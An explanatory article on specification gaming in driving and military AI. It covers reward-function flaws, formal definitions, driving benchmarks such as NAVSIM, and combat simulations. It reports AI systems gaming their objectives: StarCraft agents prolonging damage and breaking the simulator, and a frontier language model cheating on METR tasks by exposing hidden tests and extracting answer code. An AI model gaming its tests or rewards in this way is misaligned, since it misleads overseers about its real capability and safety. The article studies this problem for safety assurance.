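# Loophole exploitation in self-driving cars and military AI: cases, safety assurance and the verification of learned controllers

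## What loophole exploitation is, and why cars and weapons are hard settings for it

Loophole exploitation, also called specification gaming or reward hacking, occurs when an automated system scores well on its stated objective through behaviour its designers did not want. In a well-known example from 2016, researchers trained a program to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. They rewarded it with the game's own points, assuming that points would reflect progress in the race. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the boat instead circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the course, but still scored about 20 percent more on average than human players.

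Self-driving cars and weapons also contain components that engineers train or tune to raise a score, and their unwanted behaviour can injure or kill people. It is harder to judge how much loophole exploitation affects them in practice than the boat example suggests, because automated machines also fail for reasons unrelated to a score.

### A car that will not merge

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built a simulated driving task in which cars on a slip road try to join a busy highway. A fixed model of human driving controls most of the traffic, and a neural network controls a car on the slip road. At each step, the network receives the position and speed of its own car and of the cars directly ahead and behind, and it outputs an acceleration. A mapping from what a system observes to what it does is called a *policy*. This policy is also a *learned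 controller* because it came from training rather than hand-written rules.

A *reward function* assigns a number to each step or outcome in training, and the sum of these numbers over a run is the *return*. The *objective* is the quantity that training maximises or minimises, here the expected return. In this task, the designers wanted a short average commute, but they deliberately rewarded a high average speed across all the cars. Average speed was a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designers want.

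Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little, while larger networks learned to stop the car on the slip road and leave it there. Average speed then rose because the highway cars, which far outnumber the cars waiting to join, no longer had to make room. Average commute time also rose because the cars on the slip road were not moving.

Average speed and average trip time can rise together, as in this invented example. Nine cars are on the highway and one is on the slip road, with a route of 3 km and a run of ten minutes. If the tenth car merges, all ten travel at 25 metres per second and each trip takes 120 seconds. If it stays put, the other nine travel at 30 metres per second and the average speed rises to 27, a better score on the proxy. But those nine trips take 100 seconds each and the tenth is still unfinished after 600, so the average trip takes at least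 150 seconds.

Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed proxies in four simulated settings. In five cases the true reward fell as the learning system became more capable, and in four of those five the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size. Three of the four traffic proxies went wrong. The researchers planted these flaws, so the proportion is little evidence of how often working engineers make such mistakes. The abrupt changes are more worrying for anyone who tests vehicles, because good results from a smaller network would have given no warning.

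### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the pattern a mathematical form. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of a policy π under the true reward function, and J₂(π) for its expected return under the proxy. For a given environment and a given set of policies, the two reward functions are *hackable* if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

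J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π′ to π raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. In the highway example, π′ merges and π stops. If the set of policies contains no such pair, the reward functions are *unhackable*.

Their example is a robot that cleans three rooms, which the owner values equally. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 while cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0, although those two rooms together are worth twice as much to the owner.

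The main theorem covers all stationary policies, meaning those whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. Over that whole set, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank all policies in the same order or at least one gives every policy the same value. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. Each reward function therefore defines one direction of improvement in the space of those frequencies, and if two directions differ, some change in the frequencies raises one return and lowers the other. If the set of policies is finite and at least two of them actually behave differently, there are unhackable proxies that are neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. This is an argument for restricting what a controller may do.

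Any practical reward function for driving will leave something out, so by the theorem nearly all of them are hackable in principle. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, and they stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, since training may never find the offending policy. A later definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates, is less strict. It starts from a reference policy and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy does. For a car company, this is close to asking whether optimisation has made the car worse than the one it already had.

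Both definitions depend on the true reward, and there is no agreed one for driving. It would have to weigh progress, collisions, traffic law, fuel, comfort and the interests of people outside the car. A usable test therefore has to work without a full statement of the true reward.

### Three sources of harm, and a test

An automated vehicle or weapon can do harm in at least three ways:

- (a) An optimiser exploits its objective, as the larger networks did on the slip road.
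- (b) People wrote a rule that omits or mishandles a situation. Suppose a program forbids the car to cross a solid line, and the car therefore sits behind a broken-down lorry while fast traffic comes up from behind. The software did as its authors told it, and nothing searched for a higher score.
- (c) The system misperceives the scene. It takes a pedestrian for a post, say, and then plans quite sensibly for a street that does not exist.

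The distinction matters because these faults need different repairs. A better camera won't fix a bad reward function, and improving the reward function may not fix a hand-written rule.

The test for exploitation comes from *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021), a survey of reward functions in driving research. It compares the estimated return of the behaviour the system showed with the estimated return of the same behaviour, changed only enough to remove the undesirable part. If the original behaviour scores higher, Knox and colleagues write that a loophole in the objective "likely exists". The hedge is sensible because both returns are estimates. With the invented figures above, the stopped car scores 27 and the corrected one 25.

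Perception errors are usually failures to optimise rather than loophole exploitation. Training penalises a detector for missing a pedestrian, so the correct output would have scored better. A hand-written rule often has no score attached, so this comparison isn't possible. If the actual and intended behaviour score the same, the objective leaves out something people care about. For example, a reward for progress alone gives the same score to a gentle stop and a violent one that end at the same spot.

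Some cases can't be classified as loophole exploitation without comparing the total rewards for different behaviours. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a large reward for speed produced simulated cars that only ever accelerated and soon crashed. This was a loophole if a short fast run earned more than a long careful one, but if it earned less, the cars had simply learned badly. The researchers cut the speed reward, and at a later stage the cars changed lanes endlessly when the lanes beside them were empty. The researchers then added a constant reward for keeping to the rightmost lane. This is a *shaping reward*, an extra reward for behaviour thought to help, and it may create loopholes of its own.

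Whether a system has exploited a loophole does not depend on what the system intended. Knox and colleagues object that terms like "reward hacking" unfairly blame the agent, which has correctly optimised a flawed reward function. In late 2025, NIST, the US standards institute, took a similar position on tests of language models. It said that a solution undermines a test if it violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood.

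The following sections use the same comparison to sort accidents, benchmarks and combat trials, but the cases seldom fit neatly into one category. The comparison requires knowing the objective, which companies and armed forces rarely publish, and applying "as little as possible" requires judgement. A single crash can also involve a missed object, a poor rule and a badly weighted score. Where the objective is unknown, an observer can establish only whether the behaviour looks like exploitation.

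### Where a score enters a car or a weapon

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, describes the chain in its own system in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). A perception network fuses camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data into objects and their attributes. Another network predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on rewards and penalties) then improves the driving in simulation. Loopholes are a more natural worry at this last stage than in perception. A perception network learns from labels it cannot influence, but a planner's score depends on what the car does next, so training has many more ways to find a loophole.

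Waymo also runs a slower loop around the whole system, in which a learned evaluator, the Critic, flags poor driving on the road. Waymo retrains the driving software on improved alternatives, tests the result in simulation and has the Critic verify the fixes. The Critic's verdict is therefore a proxy for good driving. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) acknowledges that without a discerning Critic the driving software risks "grading its own homework". The driving software, simulator and Critic all derive from one underlying model. Waymo presents this as a strength, but it could also let the same error pass into both the driving software and the Critic. A separate onboard layer checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. This description relies on two of Waymo's own accounts, neither of which sets out the rewards.

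People can exploit a metric even when no learning algorithm is involved. California requires companies to report how many miles their test cars cover per disengagement, which occurs when the automated mode switches off or the safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues point out that disengagements often prevent collisions. A company that told its safety drivers to intervene less could improve its reported figure while its cars crashed more.

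Weapons can use optimisation in target recognition, guidance, manoeuvre and decision support. Target recognition typically relies on a classifier that engineers train to minimise errors on labelled images, and part of its objective is how heavily they penalise a missed target relative to a false alarm. Guidance is older and better understood. A guidance law may minimise the distance by which a missile misses, sometimes along with the effort of steering. It has few variables and leaves little room for unexpected behaviour, but it doesn't measure whether the missile is intercepting the right aircraft. Learned controllers for manoeuvre most closely resemble the boat race, since an air-combat agent can train on simulated fights with a reward for damage or position. Decision-support software ranks targets or recommends actions to a staff. If the staff judge it by the number of targets it produces,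 they are using that number as a proxy for military value.

There is little public evidence about the objectives used in fielded weapons, and a clear published example of the problem in combat comes from a game. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a research benchmark in which learned agents fight small battles as a team. Its designers rewarded damage to enemy units, including damage to their shields, which regenerate for one faction. Dharna and colleagues report that the agents learned to let these enemies recover and then damage them again, repeatedly, instead of destroying them. After the researchers closed that loophole, the agents found a way to break the simulator. This isn't evidence about real weapons, but damage is an obvious thing to reward in a combat agent, and the example shows that an agent rewarded for damage can put off winning in order to inflict more of it.

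### What raises the stakes

Much research practice assumes that a system can be reset, as a game can. Designers run a policy, notice odd behaviour, adjust the reward and run it again. On a public road, the odd behaviour may kill someone the first time it appears. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports a Waymo executive saying that AI in the physical world has no refresh button and that one has to deal with the consequences.

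The machine also acts faster than a person can correct it. A car at 100 km/h covers about 42 metres in the 1.5 seconds a driver might need to react. Two aircraft approaching each other at a combined 600 metres per second close a 12 km gap in 20 seconds. In that time, a supervisor would have to notice that something was wrong, work out what it was, and intervene.

Tests miss rare events, even over long distances. If a fleet drives 200 million miles without one type of event, the usual statistical bound (three divided by the distance, at 95 percent confidence) still allows a true rate of up to 1.5 per 100 million miles. That is higher than the death rate on American roads, which is a little over one per 100 million miles. After a substantial software change, the old miles are also weaker evidence about the new system. Simulation helps, but the type of simulation matters. *Open-loop* testing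 scores a plan against recorded data, in which the surrounding traffic is, in Waymo's words, "completely indifferent to your actions". *Closed-loop* testing lets the car's actions change what it meets next, so it can expose a plan that works only because nobody reacts. But it also lets an optimiser exploit the simulator's errors, as the StarCraft agents did.

Rare failures are a greater danger in war than on the road, because an enemy can look for the unusual circumstances that cause them and then recreate those circumstances. On the road they arise by chance. The 2025 driving study tested a mild version of this problem. It trained the surrounding cars with a reward for making the main car do badly, and the main car's return fell. Further training against such adversaries recovered some of the loss. That training covers the attacks the trainers thought to simulate, but an enemy has every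 reason to find others.

Secrecy slows learning from military failures. California requires a report for each collision of a self-driving test car, but an armed force has good reason to hide a weapon's faults, because an enemy could exploit them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the small number of known military cases whether the problem is rare or is common but not discussed publicly.

### Exploitation in the strongest systems

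METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, found little sign that more capable systems grow out of this behaviour when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, then a leading OpenAI model, in June 2026. METR's headline measure is the 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as trying to improve the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol packed exploits into intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and in another task it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer.

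The measured horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with such runs:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software, though METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect the rate. Measurement has remained difficult since then. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, reports that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure. Like METR, a study cited by NIST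 found that cheating can rise with skill. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic gave language models impossible versions of common benchmarks, and the more capable models generally cheated more.

OpenAI has also reported that in July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both findings come from software agents that could write and run code, which allows a far wider range of actions than steering and braking. They show that very capable systems still exploit loopholes, but not how often a driving policy or a missile would do so.

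## Reward functions in research on learned driving

Companies seldom publish the rewards they train on, but academic researchers usually do, at least in outline. Knox and colleagues surveyed how researchers designed rewards in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, all published between 2017 and 2020. Their survey came out in 2021, with a journal version in 2023.

They picked ten of the papers for closer study, arbitrarily by their own account. Only one of the ten fully specified its learning task, so they also wrote to the papers' authors. They then applied eight checks, several of which need only pen and paper. A reward function that fails any of the first four is flawed, and failing any of the last four is a warning sign.

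| Check | What it looks for | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of driving rather than for outcomes, with no guarantee that they do no harm | 13 of 19 papers used shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
| Order of preference | A plainly worse trip that scores higher than a better one | 7 of 9 reward functions scored a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | The crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same | None of the 9 demanded safer driving than a drunk 16–17-year-old's |
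| Learnable loopholes | Unwanted behaviour that earns reward | No catastrophic case, one milder one |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that people care about and the reward omits | No count |
| Redundant attributes | One outcome that the reward counts twice | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Rewards that researchers adjust until the trained car behaves well | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
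| Incomplete description | Missing details of the reward, the time step or the conditions that end a run | 9 of the 10 papers studied closely |

### Hints about how to drive

Most of what matters about a trip becomes clear only at its end, but if a learning system receives a single reward after twenty minutes, it is hard to determine which of its thousands of steering and braking commands earned it. Researchers therefore add shaping rewards, which give feedback at every step. In the papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed, cars earned extra reward for overtaking or for keeping their distance from other vehicles. They lost reward for leaving the centre of the lane, for changing lanes, for not steering straight ahead and, in one paper, for having the turn signal on.

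Most of these are sensible habits, but they are wrong in some situations. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. A penalty for fuel use might also discourage a burst of acceleration that would avoid a collision, but fuel is a real cost, and if the designers have weighted it correctly against collisions, they would want whatever trade the car makes between the two. Nobody wants lane-keeping for its own sake, so a car that gives up safety to change lanes less often is a worse car.

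In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed a safe way to give hints through extra rewards. Designers assign a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s and reward the change in it. Without discounting, a move from s to s′ earns a bonus of Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The bonuses along a route add up to the last potential minus the first, so a car that drives in a circle back to the same state gains nothing. If all end states have the same potential, every trip from a given start receives the same total bonus, so the bonus cannot change which policy is best.

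Eight of the ten closely studied papers used shaping. None of the eight offered a guarantee of this kind or separated the shaping from the true reward, and only two acknowledged the shaping. One of those two describes a car trained in a racing video game with the reward v(cos α − d), where v is speed along the track, α is the angle between the car's heading and the track's, and d is the distance from the middle of the road. A good racing driver cuts across the inside of a bend, but this car stayed in the middle, as its designers reported, because leaving the middle reduced its reward. This is the only learned loophole that Knox and colleagues identify in the driving papers.

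Standard textbooks advise designers to reward outcomes and leave the method to the learner, but outcomes are also hard to specify. If the reward for progress is the fraction of the route completed, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second taxi, and most passengers presumably would too.

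### Crashing halfway or staying parked

To compare reward functions on safety, Knox and colleagues imagined three trips: the car arrives, it drives well until it crashes halfway, or it never leaves its parking place. Almost anyone would rank arriving first and crashing last. The researchers could estimate the returns for nine of the ten papers (in the tenth, a collision seemed impossible), and seven of those nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

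The paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, is one of the seven. Its reward function gave 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. It took away 2 points when the car moved fully onto the pavement or into the opposite lane. The charge for a collision was 0.00002 times the damage, which Knox and colleagues put on a scale from 0 to 1. For a 1 km trip at 60 km/h they obtained:

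- arriving: 1,000 + 3 = 1,003
- crashing halfway: 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002 ≈ 501
- staying parked: 0

Wrecking the car lowers the reward by as much as losing a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. In another of the seven, a car at 60 km/h gained 60 points every tenth of a second and lost 100 for hitting a pedestrian, so it could regain those points in about 0.17 seconds.

In the CARLA example, arriving scores about twice as much as crashing halfway, mainly because a crash ends the run and forfeits the reward for the second half, so these numbers don't mean that a trained car would try to crash. The defect matters when safe arrival is uncertain. Even a certain crash halfway scores higher than staying parked, so no level of danger would make staying parked worthwhile.

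One of the seven reward functions belonged to the racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The calculation also ignores discounting, the common practice of giving later rewards less weight in training, though discounting would not reverse the order in the CARLA example. Perhaps more important, all seven used shaping, while the two that ranked the trips correctly did not. Two papers are too few to establish a rule, but it is clear how shaping can produce a wrong ranking. When a car earns points at every step for speed or tidy driving, the points from half a trip can easily outweigh a single penalty at the end.

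### The crash rate implied by a reward function

Even a reward function that ranks the three trips correctly may put too low a price on crashes. To find the price, Knox and colleagues used a standard idea from utility theory. Suppose a car that sets out arrives with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. At some value of p, setting out and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(idle) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

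Here G is the return of each trip. Solving for p gives the *indifference point*:

p = [G(idle) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(crash)]

A car that arrives less often than this would score higher by staying parked. To convert p into a distance, note that for every crash there are p/(1 − p) successful trips. The car covers the full trip length L on each of those, and half of it on the trip that ends in the crash:

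kilometres per crash = [p/(1 − p) + 0.5] × L

Suppose a 10 km trip has a return of 0 for staying parked, +100 for arriving and −100 for crashing. Driving and staying parked then have the same expected return when the probability of arriving, p, is 100/200 = 0.5. At that probability, the car completes p/(1 − p) = 1 trip per crash. If the crash happens on average halfway through another trip, the car drives 1.5 × 10 = 15 km per crash. A car that crashes every 20 km therefore has a higher expected return from driving than from staying parked.

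Suppose the designers want at least a million kilometres per crash. The bracket must then equal 100,000, so p/(1 − p) must be 99,999.5. Because staying parked has a return of 0, that ratio is the size of the crash return divided by the return for arriving. With +100 for arriving, the crash return must therefore be −9,999,950, or about −10 million.

A designer who adjusts weights by hand is unlikely to choose such a number, but it isn't absurd. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every part of a driving reward in money, and note that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If the points in the example were dollars, the penalty would be close to the official value of one death. However, most crashes kill nobody, and few 10 km trips are worth $100.

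The two reward functions that passed the earlier comparison do badly here. One, from 2018, was used to train a car to cross a junction. It gave 1 point for getting across and subtracted 10 for a collision and 0.01 for each time step. Knox and colleagues estimated returns of 0.8 for success, −10.1 for a crash and −1 for staying put until time ran out. This gives p = 9.1/10.9 ≈ 0.835 and one crash every 0.11 km. The distance is a slightly unfair measure, because the whole task was a 20-metre crossing with none of the easy driving that most real journeys include. But the probability alone shows that the reward function is badly flawed, since the car could crash on 16 percent of its crossings and still score better than one that waited.

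The stricter of the two was 1.02 km per crash, for LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds. (The appendix prints a crash return of −515.71, apparently a misprint, since the published reward formula gives about −2,342, which reproduces the 1.02 km.) Knox and colleagues took the crash rate of American drivers aged 16 and 17 and multiplied it by 37 to estimate the rate for drunk drivers of that age. By their estimate, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as those drunk drivers and still be acceptable under the LeTS-Drive reward.

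### Rewards that teach a car to stand still

LeTS-Drive's reward function consists entirely of penalties for time, acceleration and collisions. The car gets no reward for arriving, but the time penalty stops accumulating. Knox and colleagues assumed that a parked car accumulates this penalty until a two-minute limit and so loses 120 points, while a car that completes the trip loses about 31. If they had assumed no penalty for declining a trip, staying parked would have scored higher than even a perfect drive.

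If the designers also remove the penalties for time and acceleration, only the collision penalty remains. Let C be its size and q the probability that a trip ends in a collision. Driving has an expected return of −qC and parking has a return of 0, so parking has the higher return whenever q is above zero. Raising C widens the gap. Parking is a loophole by the test in the previous section. If driving carried no risk, both would have a return of 0, and the fault would be the lack of a reward for making progress.

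Rewards of this type still appear in research. In *DriveMind*, Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2025) compared their method with fourteen others, two of which they describe as applying only a binary collision penalty. *DriveMind* ends a training run if the car stays below 1 km/h for 90 seconds, and several earlier projects had similar rules. Such a rule saves computing time, but it doesn't by itself discourage stalling. Under a pure collision penalty, a run that ends because the car has stalled still scores 0, the highest possible score. The rule discourages stalling only if stalling also brings a penalty or makes the car miss reward it could have earned.

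A reward for arriving solves the problem in theory, but training can still fail. With the −10 million penalty from the worked example, driving has a higher expected reward than staying parked only if fewer than about one trip in 100,000 ends in a crash. An untrained network crashes on almost every trip, so it correctly learns to stay parked. It then gathers no more experience that could help it learn to drive better. This is the main practical argument for lenient collision penalties, and Knox and colleagues take it seriously.

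They reply that leniency should not be permanent, because a penalty mild enough for a beginner becomes too mild as the car improves. They suggest starting from a policy that can already drive reasonably well. Another option is to set the true penalty at the outset, but begin training with a smaller one and raise it in stages to the true value. The leniency is then a temporary shaping reward, and the final objective is the one the designers meant. Both suggestions are plausible, but the survey did not test them. It leaves for future work a demonstration that a car can learn from a reward function that passes the checks.

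### The stopped car at the merge

Rewarding speed can also teach a car to stand still. In a merging experiment by Pan and colleagues, larger networks held their car on the slip road so that the highway traffic could flow faster. The full objective in their traffic tasks was to keep both commute times and acceleration low.

The researchers call substituting average velocity for commute time an *ontological* error, meaning that the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same idea. They also built proxies with *misweighting*, where the quantities are right but their relative importance is wrong, and with errors of *scope*, where the proxy covers only some of the places or times that matter. In the traffic tasks, setting the penalty for lane changes too low did harm, as did measuring velocity only near the merge, but setting the penalty for acceleration too low did not.

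The researchers varied the learning system's capability by changing the width and depth of its networks, which changed the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. The abrupt change at the merge is hard to predict because it isn't obvious why stopping, one of the simplest things a car can do, should take a larger network.

Pan and colleagues also kept the network at one size and varied how finely they rounded the car's acceleration commands. Finer control, which engineers would normally regard as an improvement, left the proxy reward roughly unchanged and lowered the true reward.

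The designers could perhaps have spotted the bad proxy at the merge beforehand. The researchers measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs, and average velocity at the merge was the only proxy with a negative correlation. In the other cases that went wrong, the two rewards mostly rose and fell together, but they still diverged under optimisation.

The researchers also tried to detect bad policies automatically, by comparing each policy's actions with those of a small network that people had checked and trusted. For the merge they had 23 policies, 7 of which one researcher had labelled problematic. They scored each detector by how often it would rate a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, for which guessing gives 50 percent. The three detectors scored 53, 55 and 71 percent. They compared only the statistics of the cars' actions,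 whereas a person watching the simulation would presumably notice a motionless car within seconds.

### What research rewards can tell us about real cars

The reward functions in the survey were research tools, written mostly for simulated cars, and a mild collision penalty is a reasonable way to help a controller that is still learning to drive. Knox and colleagues say they don't mean to condemn the work. They also report finding no blatantly catastrophic loophole in the driving papers, such as a car circling for points as the racing boat did.

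Their tentative explanation is that researchers had tuned the rewards by trial and error. All eight teams that described their process had written the reward as a weighted sum, trained a car, watched it and adjusted the terms or weights until it drove acceptably. If a car had gone round in circles, the team would have adjusted the reward again. The 2025 study of adversarial traffic described earlier used the same process.

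This explanation is only partly reassuring. Tuning removes the faults that the team saw with the roads, algorithm and length of training it used. Knox and colleagues suspect that researchers usually train for longer once they have settled on a reward, and others may then use it in places where nobody has tested it. At the merge, a larger network or finer control was enough to bring out a fault. Loopholes that lower performance without ruining it are also harder to see. Knox and colleagues do accept tuning for shaping rewards that designers keep separate from the true reward, and when watching the car has changed the designers' view of good driving.

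The papers also make it hard to tell exploitation from poor learning. Only three of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping reported their cars' returns. The others used separate measures, such as how often the car crashed. Without the returns, a reader cannot tell whether frequent crashes came from a weak algorithm or from a reward that penalized crashes too little.

The survey is therefore good evidence that published driving rewards weighted risk badly, but weak evidence that cars trained on them exploited the error. It offers no direct evidence about the rewards companies use.

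### Reward design since the survey

More recent work has changed the form of the rewards more than researchers' habits in designing them. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers around 100 papers that use the CARLA simulator. More than 80 percent of them rely on model-free methods, which learn from experience without building an explicit model of how the world responds. The review lists sparse rewards and safety guarantees among the open problems, so researchers are still tempted to add hints. One study it covers lists less overcautious driving among its improvements over a standard algorithm, so excessive caution also remains a problem.

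Some of the studies in the review treat safety and speed separately instead of adding them into one reward. One group trains a separate agent for each and gives priority to the safety agent. Another sets a limit on unsafe behaviour and maximises reward within it, using a Lagrangian method. In such methods, a multiplier weights safety violations and rises during training while the car exceeds the limit. Designers can then choose a tolerable level of risk directly instead of guessing the penalty that would produce it. The limit's usefulness still depends on how well the chosen measure captures unsafe behaviour.

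Part of the reward in *DriveMind* multiplies four scores between 0 and 1, for speed, lane centring, heading and stability, so a zero on any one of them makes the whole product zero. The method adds this product to several other terms, so a zero removes a bonus for a moment but doesn't impose a penalty. This is weaker than the hard safety veto that Wasif and colleagues describe. Lane centring is also one of the hints that the 2021 survey criticised. A car that swerves around a child may score close to zero on centring and stability even though swerving is the right thing to do. Further terms use a model trained on images and text to judge whether the scene looks more like "the car is about to crash" or "no collisions occur". Wasif and colleagues report that the car completed 98 percent of its routes with almost no collisions in the simulated town where it had trained. That is a good driving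 result, but it doesn't establish what the reward would favour in situations the town did not contain.

Researchers have made less progress on checking rewards than on designing them. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive framework for validating a driving reward apart from the eight manual checks. It describes some of those as impractical for a task as complex as driving, particularly the search for behaviour that the reward encourages by accident, and proposes software that generates critical scenarios as a first step towards automatic checks. Anyone with the reward function, a typical trip length and a few assumptions about speed can spend an afternoon comparing the rewards for arriving, crashing and staying parked, without such software. The same questions apply when researchers use a benchmark's score as the reward, as some now do.

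## A driving benchmark used as a training target

NAVSIM is a public benchmark that scores a planned path for the next four seconds of driving. Researchers from the University of Tübingen, NVIDIA and several other institutions released it in 2024, and 143 teams entered the first competition. Some research groups now train on the score as well as report it.

The designers wanted a better measure than displacement error, the distance between a planned path and the one a human driver took in the same scene. Displacement error penalises a safe path merely for differing from the human's. *NAVSIM* (2024) also notes that a small network given only the car's own motion, with no view of the road, had matched the best displacement errors on an earlier benchmark. About three quarters of that benchmark's scenes involved driving straight ahead, so continuing the current motion was usually a good guess.

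### How NAVSIM scores a plan

Each test starts from one moment in a recorded drive. The planner receives camera and lidar data, the car's speed and acceleration, and an instruction to go left, straight or right. It returns a path for the next four seconds and cannot revise it. A simulated controller then steers a simple model of the car along the path, while all other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does.

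The result is the Predictive Driver Model Score, or PDMS:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 1 if the car hits nothing, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 0 if it hits a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist. Some collisions don't count, such as those that happen while the car is standing still.
- DAC (drivable-area compliance) is 1 if the car stays on the drivable surface and 0 if it leaves it.
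- TTC (time to collision) falls from 1 to 0 if the car ever comes too close to a collision, assuming that it holds its current speed and heading.
- C (comfort) is 1 if acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, stay within fixed limits. Otherwise it is 0.
- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route as a fraction of what a rule-based reference planner could safely cover.

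Suppose a car hits nothing, stays on the road, keeps a safe margin and drives smoothly, but makes only 80 percent of the possible progress. Its score is (5 + 2 + 4)/12 = 0.917. Hitting a static object would halve the score to 0.458, and hitting a pedestrian would reduce it to 0. An uncomfortable ride would lower the score by 2/12, or 0.167, the same as losing 40 percentage points of progress.

The same car would still score 0.917 if it drove on the wrong side of the road and the five terms kept their values. NAVSIM's software computes driving-direction compliance, but PDMS gives it a weight of zero.

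The benchmark applies the formula to each scene separately and reports the average score. *S2Planner* (2026) warns that putting the average of each term into the formula does not reproduce that score. The designers also removed scenes in which a car holding a constant speed and heading would score above 0.8, and scenes in which the human driver scored below 0.8. The human drivers average 95 percent on the remaining scenes, partly because this filtering removed their worst results.

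### Training on the score

A planner can train on PDMS directly by receiving it as a reward in reinforcement learning. *FlowR2A* (2026) uses the score both to construct its reward and to evaluate the result. Other planners learn to predict how the benchmark would score each of many candidate paths they generate, then follow the path with the highest predicted score. *FPD-Drive* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker NIO, picks from 64 candidates this way and reports a PDMS of 95.5 percent, slightly above the human average.

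Using a learned prediction of the benchmark score adds a second proxy, because the benchmark is already a proxy for good driving. Ang, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn in *CLOVER* that directly maximising the predicted score can exploit the predictor's errors. Their planner therefore learns from high-scoring candidate paths, while a penalty keeps its new paths close to those of an earlier version.

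These are research planners. Carmakers' staff wrote some of the papers, but no deployed car is known to have trained on a NAVSIM score.

### Wrong-way driving at no cost

In *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026), Zhu, Qu and colleagues at the University of North Texas and Toyota InfoTech Labs examined whether planners drive better after training has raised their scores. They began with the missing direction term. They took simulated cars that followed the centre of the route and shifted their paths sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 metres at the same speed. They kept only pairs of paths that passed the collision and road checks, had identical comfort and time-to-collision scores and differed in progress by less than 0.1 metres.

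This left 42 pairs across 37 scenes. The researchers verified on the map that the shifted cars travelled an average of 8.80 metres against the traffic direction, but the average score differed by only 0.000019. When they recalculated the scores so that a direction violation could cancel the whole score, the wrong-way paths lost an average of 0.797.

The researchers had constructed these paths, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether a trained planner would drive that way. To find out, they compared published planners before and after optimisation. Most had learned first by imitating recorded human driving and then by reinforcement learning. The DiffusionDrive row compares two released versions of one planner. Heading jitter measures, in radians, how erratically a planned path turns from one segment to the next, so lower is better.

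| Planner | PDMS | Direction compliance | Heading jitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.981 → 0.968 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

All five scores rose, but direction compliance fell in both ReCogDrive models and in DiffusionDrive, by slightly more than one percentage point at most. Qwen-Drive's small drop did not pass the researchers' statistical checks. The increase in jitter was much larger, with ReCogDrive-2B's planned paths becoming more than three times as erratic.

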